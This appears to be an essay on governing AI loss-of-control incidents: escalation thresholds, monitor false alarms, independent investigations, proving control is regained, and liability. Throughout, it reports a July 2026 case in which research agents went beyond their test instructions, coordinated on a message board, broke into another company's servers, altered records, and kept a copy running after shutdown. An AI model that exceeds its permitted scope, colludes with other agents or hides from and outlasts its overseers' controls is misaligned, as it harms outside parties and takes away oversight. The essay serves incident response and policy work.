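The best second signal therefore comes from a machine the agent cannot reach, preferably one run by another organisation. In July, Hugging Face's logs provided such a signal, since any changes the agents made to OpenAI's records would not have affected them. But the logs were less reliable as evidence of what the agents did on Hugging Face's own servers after gaining administrator access there.

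### Eight criteria for escalation

Even a well-supported alarm is of little use without a rule for what to do next. In a 2025 study for RAND, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for an emergency response. They also found that AI companies' published safety policies took no consistent approach to escalation. Researchers disagreed about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs were best. Detection depended on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. The study recommended that developers write clear escalation protocols and practise using them.

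In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (April 2026), Gomez, Ball and colleagues proposed rules for deciding when an incident needs an international response. They considered 27 possible factors and kept eight criteria, which an official would work through in order.

| Criterion | What the answer leads to |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Was AI a cause? | If not, discard the case; if unclear, gather more evidence |
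| 2. Is the system in scope? | If not, discard |
| 3. Does an immediate trigger apply? | If so, escalate |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | If so, assess the related incidents together |
| 5. Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Does containing its spread need action abroad? | If so, escalate |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? | If so, escalate |
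| 8. Was it a near miss that could happen elsewhere? | If so, send an alert; if not, discard |

The first two criteria filter out cases that don't belong in the process. The third matters most for loss of control because it can be met without any harm. An official would escalate at once if an AI system had given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone had exfiltrated the weights of a dangerous model and nobody had confirmed containment, or if the developer lacked "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" a system or network of agents.

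Gomez and colleagues give three reasons for acting before harm occurs in these cases: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. For example, a developer may know that its weights have been stolen but cannot see what the thief does with them. Public health offers a precedent, since countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, however mild the outbreak seems.

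The word "confirmed" is a good choice because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer does not know whether it can stop a system, the trigger applies. But the July breakout exposed a gap in the criterion three months later. If an official had asked OpenAI on July 12 whether it could shut down its agents, OpenAI could truthfully have said yes, even though it did not know that the agents were inside Hugging Face. The question should also cover whether the developer can locate every running copy and see what it is doing.

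Gomez and colleagues left out the intentions of the people or systems involved, because officials can rarely establish them in the first hours. They also left out how long detection took, because they think it reflects the monitoring rather than the incident. This second omission is less convincing for loss of control. If an agent has run unseen for two months, it has had time to make copies and open accounts, so the official should assume a larger incident.

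### Where the criteria gave unclear answers

The team tried its criteria on ten real incidents and some invented variations. It escalated five, including a China-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The team did the scoring itself and acknowledges that other assessors might have reached different results.

Only one of the ten cases, in which the agent MJ Rathbun attacked a software maintainer in a blog post, directly concerned loss of control. The case received an alert. A strict reading of the third criterion might have required escalation, because nobody had traced the agent to a model and so no developer could confirm that it was able to intervene. An international response to one blog post would have been disproportionate. The criterion needs a minimum level of danger, as the one for stolen weights already has.

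Other cases exposed different problems:

- **Unknown causes.** The team discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, although its own rules call for more evidence when AI's role is unclear.
- **Military systems.** The proposal excludes no field of use, but the team discarded a case about Israeli military targeting systems as out of scope. A country applying the criteria would have to settle this before it could assess copies of a model on a defence network.
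- **Harm that nearly happened.** Researchers found an exposed database with about 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents and reported it before anyone did much damage. The severity scale measures actual harm, so the case scored low there, and only the criterion for near misses caught it.
- **Harm without a beginning.** Psychological harm from chatbots is continuous and worldwide, so it would meet the criterion on cross-border spread every day.

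For continuous harm, the team suggests copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses rise above a set level. Developers could do the same with minor violations by agents. If agents try to leave their sandboxes in one run in 10,000, a rise to one in 1,000 deserves attention even if every attempt fails.

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that criteria work only if the person applying them can get the necessary data. In most of the ten cases, some of that data was missing, usually because an AI company held the records and had no legal duty to share them.

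### One threshold or several

A single threshold for loss of control would have to serve both an engineer deciding whether to pause a test and a minister deciding whether to shut down a service that millions of people use.

The right threshold for an action depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let F be the cost of acting when nothing is wrong, and D the extra damage from failing to act when something is. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of a real departure is above

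F ÷ (F + D)

The costs in the next table are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be.

| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Damage from not acting if it is real | Act above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer looks at the alarm | $100 | $10 million | 0.001% |
| The developer pauses the run | $10,000 | $10 million | 0.1% |
| The developer reports to a regulator | $100,000 | $10 million | 1% |
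| The government orders a public service to shut down | $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% |

With the error rates from the earlier example, one alarm justifies a check but falls just short of justifying a pause. Two independent signals raise the probability of a real incident to 45%, which justifies a pause and a report. The emergency order would require a third signal. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing tests makes sense on these figures because staff check the alarm first, and an alarm they can't rule out is more likely to be real.

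Graded levels can reflect these differences. Gomez and colleagues use a five-level scale of harm and escalate at the top two levels. Apollo's degrees of loss of control also depend on damage, so neither scale can rank an agent that has escaped but not yet caused harm. For loss of control, the levels should depend on the strength of the evidence and on which powers the developer has lost.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarizes a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, recommends mandatory reporting for severe incidents and voluntary reporting for near misses. It also recommends that governments set explicit thresholds in advance for using emergency powers. Setting a low threshold for reporting and a high one for emergency orders is sound, but making the reporting of all near misses voluntary would be a mistake. Under that rule, a developer could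 have withheld the most useful warning anyone had before July, a message board on which its agents planned to cheat.

### False alarms and delay

False alarms take up staff time, and if every alarm creates a duty to report, they also give a developer a reason to make its monitor less sensitive. Suppose the developer changes the settings so that the monitor catches only half of real departures but wrongly flags only one harmless run in 100,000. In the earlier example, false alarms would fall from 10,000 to 100 and the monitor would look much more accurate, but it would miss five of the ten departures instead of one.

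Punishment strengthens this incentive. The experts whose views The Future Society summarised warned that punitive rules discourage disclosure, that purely voluntary systems miss serious harm, and that mandatory ones can produce reports written only to comply. A regulator could reduce the problem by penalising poor monitoring more heavily than an honest report. Because a developer that reports few incidents may have safe agents or a weak monitor, the regulator would need to know how many runs the monitor covers and how many planted departures it catches.

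Delay matters most when the harm cannot be undone. Gomez and colleagues draw on an argument from environmental economics that keeping one's options open has a value of its own when an action may cause permanent damage and better information is on its way. They therefore want officials to assume the worst outcome consistent with the first reports and lower the rating later. This is sensible for a suspected theft of weights, since a week's delay may give the thief time to make more copies. It would not work for raw alarms, because officials would have to treat 10,000 of them as worst cases, so the developer has to check the alarms first.

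Faster detection does not guarantee a faster response. In one case that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after the review began. An agent taking one action every five seconds could take 1,800 actions in that time. Pausing the run during the review would have caused very little disruption.

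### Who should decide

The developer has to make the first decision, because only it can pause its agents within minutes. But it has the most to lose from declaring that it has lost control. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the first to see a danger and have the least incentive to report it.

Employees who disagree with their company's decision can put their jobs at risk by telling outsiders. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, call it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised concerns about its internal processes. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out about safety, but the researchers dispute its account. Somani and colleagues had already recommended legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

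The victim of an attack can notice it before the developer does. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. A victim can establish that a break-in happened, but not whether the developer of the attacking model could have stopped it. A victim's report should oblige developers to search their own logs, which might have saved several days in July.

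An outside evaluator can examine evidence that the victim never sees. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's fix would address it. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

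Its investigation at OpenAI was more limited.

| What METR asked for in general | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | Slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Staff answered their questions |
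| Searches of the training data | Earlier incidents during training were out of scope |
| Assessment of the planned remedy | Out of scope |

Critics objected that an investigation cannot be independent if the company under investigation chooses the questions, can redact the answers and decides whether to invite the investigators again. Some called for compulsory investigations like those that follow plane crashes. METR stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six and supplied much more data on request. The investigation's terms give little reason to doubt what METR found about the agents' behaviour, but they kept METR from determining whether OpenAI's safeguards could have stopped the agents, which is the main question about control.

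According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's October review of its risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. However, the veto makes a favourable review less informative, because readers might never have seen an unfavourable one.

Evaluators who work inside a company all year would avoid some of these problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to offer such a service, but the dates support its claim. On May 26, more than six weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff saw an agent using a message board.

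The official finding should come from a regulator, which can demand records and does not need an invitation to investigate. However, The Future Society observes that regulators often lack technical skill, and that government AI safety institutes have this skill but no enforcement powers. If the institutes were given those powers, they could lose the access that developers now grant them voluntarily. A practical arrangement would be for evaluators to collect the evidence and send it directly to the regulator, without the developer's approval. The developer could reply to the findings but not edit them.

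### Showing that control has been regained

Gomez and colleagues separate recovery into four layers: halting the harmful process, regaining the ability to direct, modify or shut down the system, restoring its earlier technical state, and repairing the effects on society. They expect officials to be able to assess the first within hours and the second within days or weeks. If control cannot be restored, they treat the last two layers as irreversible too.

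The July breakout illustrates the distinction between halting harm and regaining control. Hugging Face halted the attack on its servers on July 13, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI shut down the research models on July 23, but announcing then that everything was under control would have been wrong, because staff found another active version six days later.

OpenAI had also restarted its tests too soon after rebuilding the package store. Before a developer declares that it has regained control, it should be able to show that:

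- it has matched its list of copies against what is actually running, and has stopped or regained command of each one;
- it has revoked every credential that the agents held or created, and the services concerned have confirmed this;
- it has removed the agents' files, scripts and accounts;
- people have tried to use the old escape route and failed;
- nothing suspicious has happened for long enough, according to records that the agents could not alter.

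How long investigators need to watch for a surviving copy depends on how often they would notice its activity. If they would notice activity once every m days on average, at random times, the chance of seeing nothing for t days would be e^(−t/m). If a copy acts once a week and has a 50% chance of being noticed each time, m is 14, so the chance of seeing nothing would be 12% over 30 days and 5% over 42. If investigators initially put the chance that a copy had survived at 20%, 42 days of seeing nothing would reduce it to about 1%.

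This calculation does not work for a copy that is deliberately waiting, or for stolen weights on a private computer. In those cases, the developer can say only that it has regained control of the copies it knows about.

### What the label does in court

A finding that a developer lost control of its AI system does not settle who must pay for the damage. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

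If Hugging Face sued in California, for example, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents chose to attack without instructions. It could argue that the attack was unforeseeable, but that would be difficult because METR had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions in its study of early 2026, in which OpenAI took part. OpenAI's staff had also seen agents on the message board in May.

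California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, a claim that does not depend on whether OpenAI lost control. The state can ask why OpenAI did not stop the agents if the company says it could have at any time, or why it ran the test if the company says it could not have stopped them. Calling the incident a "loss of control" could still influence a judge or jury, because the phrase can sound like an accident that nobody could have prevented.

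Nguyen and colleagues make a similar objection to the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned". They argue that an AI system's actions result from human decisions, and that investigators who start with the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. They count 64 days from OpenAI's first sighting of the message board to its discovery of the last active version, and blame the decisions OpenAI's staff made in that time. They also note that public officials now use this language. In September, Painter gave METR's evidence at a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

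This is a fair criticism of the word "rogue", which suggests an independent will and leaves out the people whose decisions made the attack possible. But investigators cannot judge the managers' decisions without studying what the model did and why. The test's instructions limited agents to one specified flaw, but they attacked another company anyway. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents, which might explain why they joined in so readily. If so, a training decision contributed to the attack, and investigators who looked only at sandboxes and alerts would miss it. METR could not pursue the question because it was out of scope.

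Nguyen and colleagues go too far in saying there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled, since OpenAI tried to restrict them by rebuilding the store and failed. A finding can avoid the argument about words by recording what the agents did, which powers the developer had at each point, and who decided not to use those powers. METR's term "rogue deployment" is acceptable despite the word "rogue", because it depends on whether people knew about the agents and had given permission, which can be checked against records.
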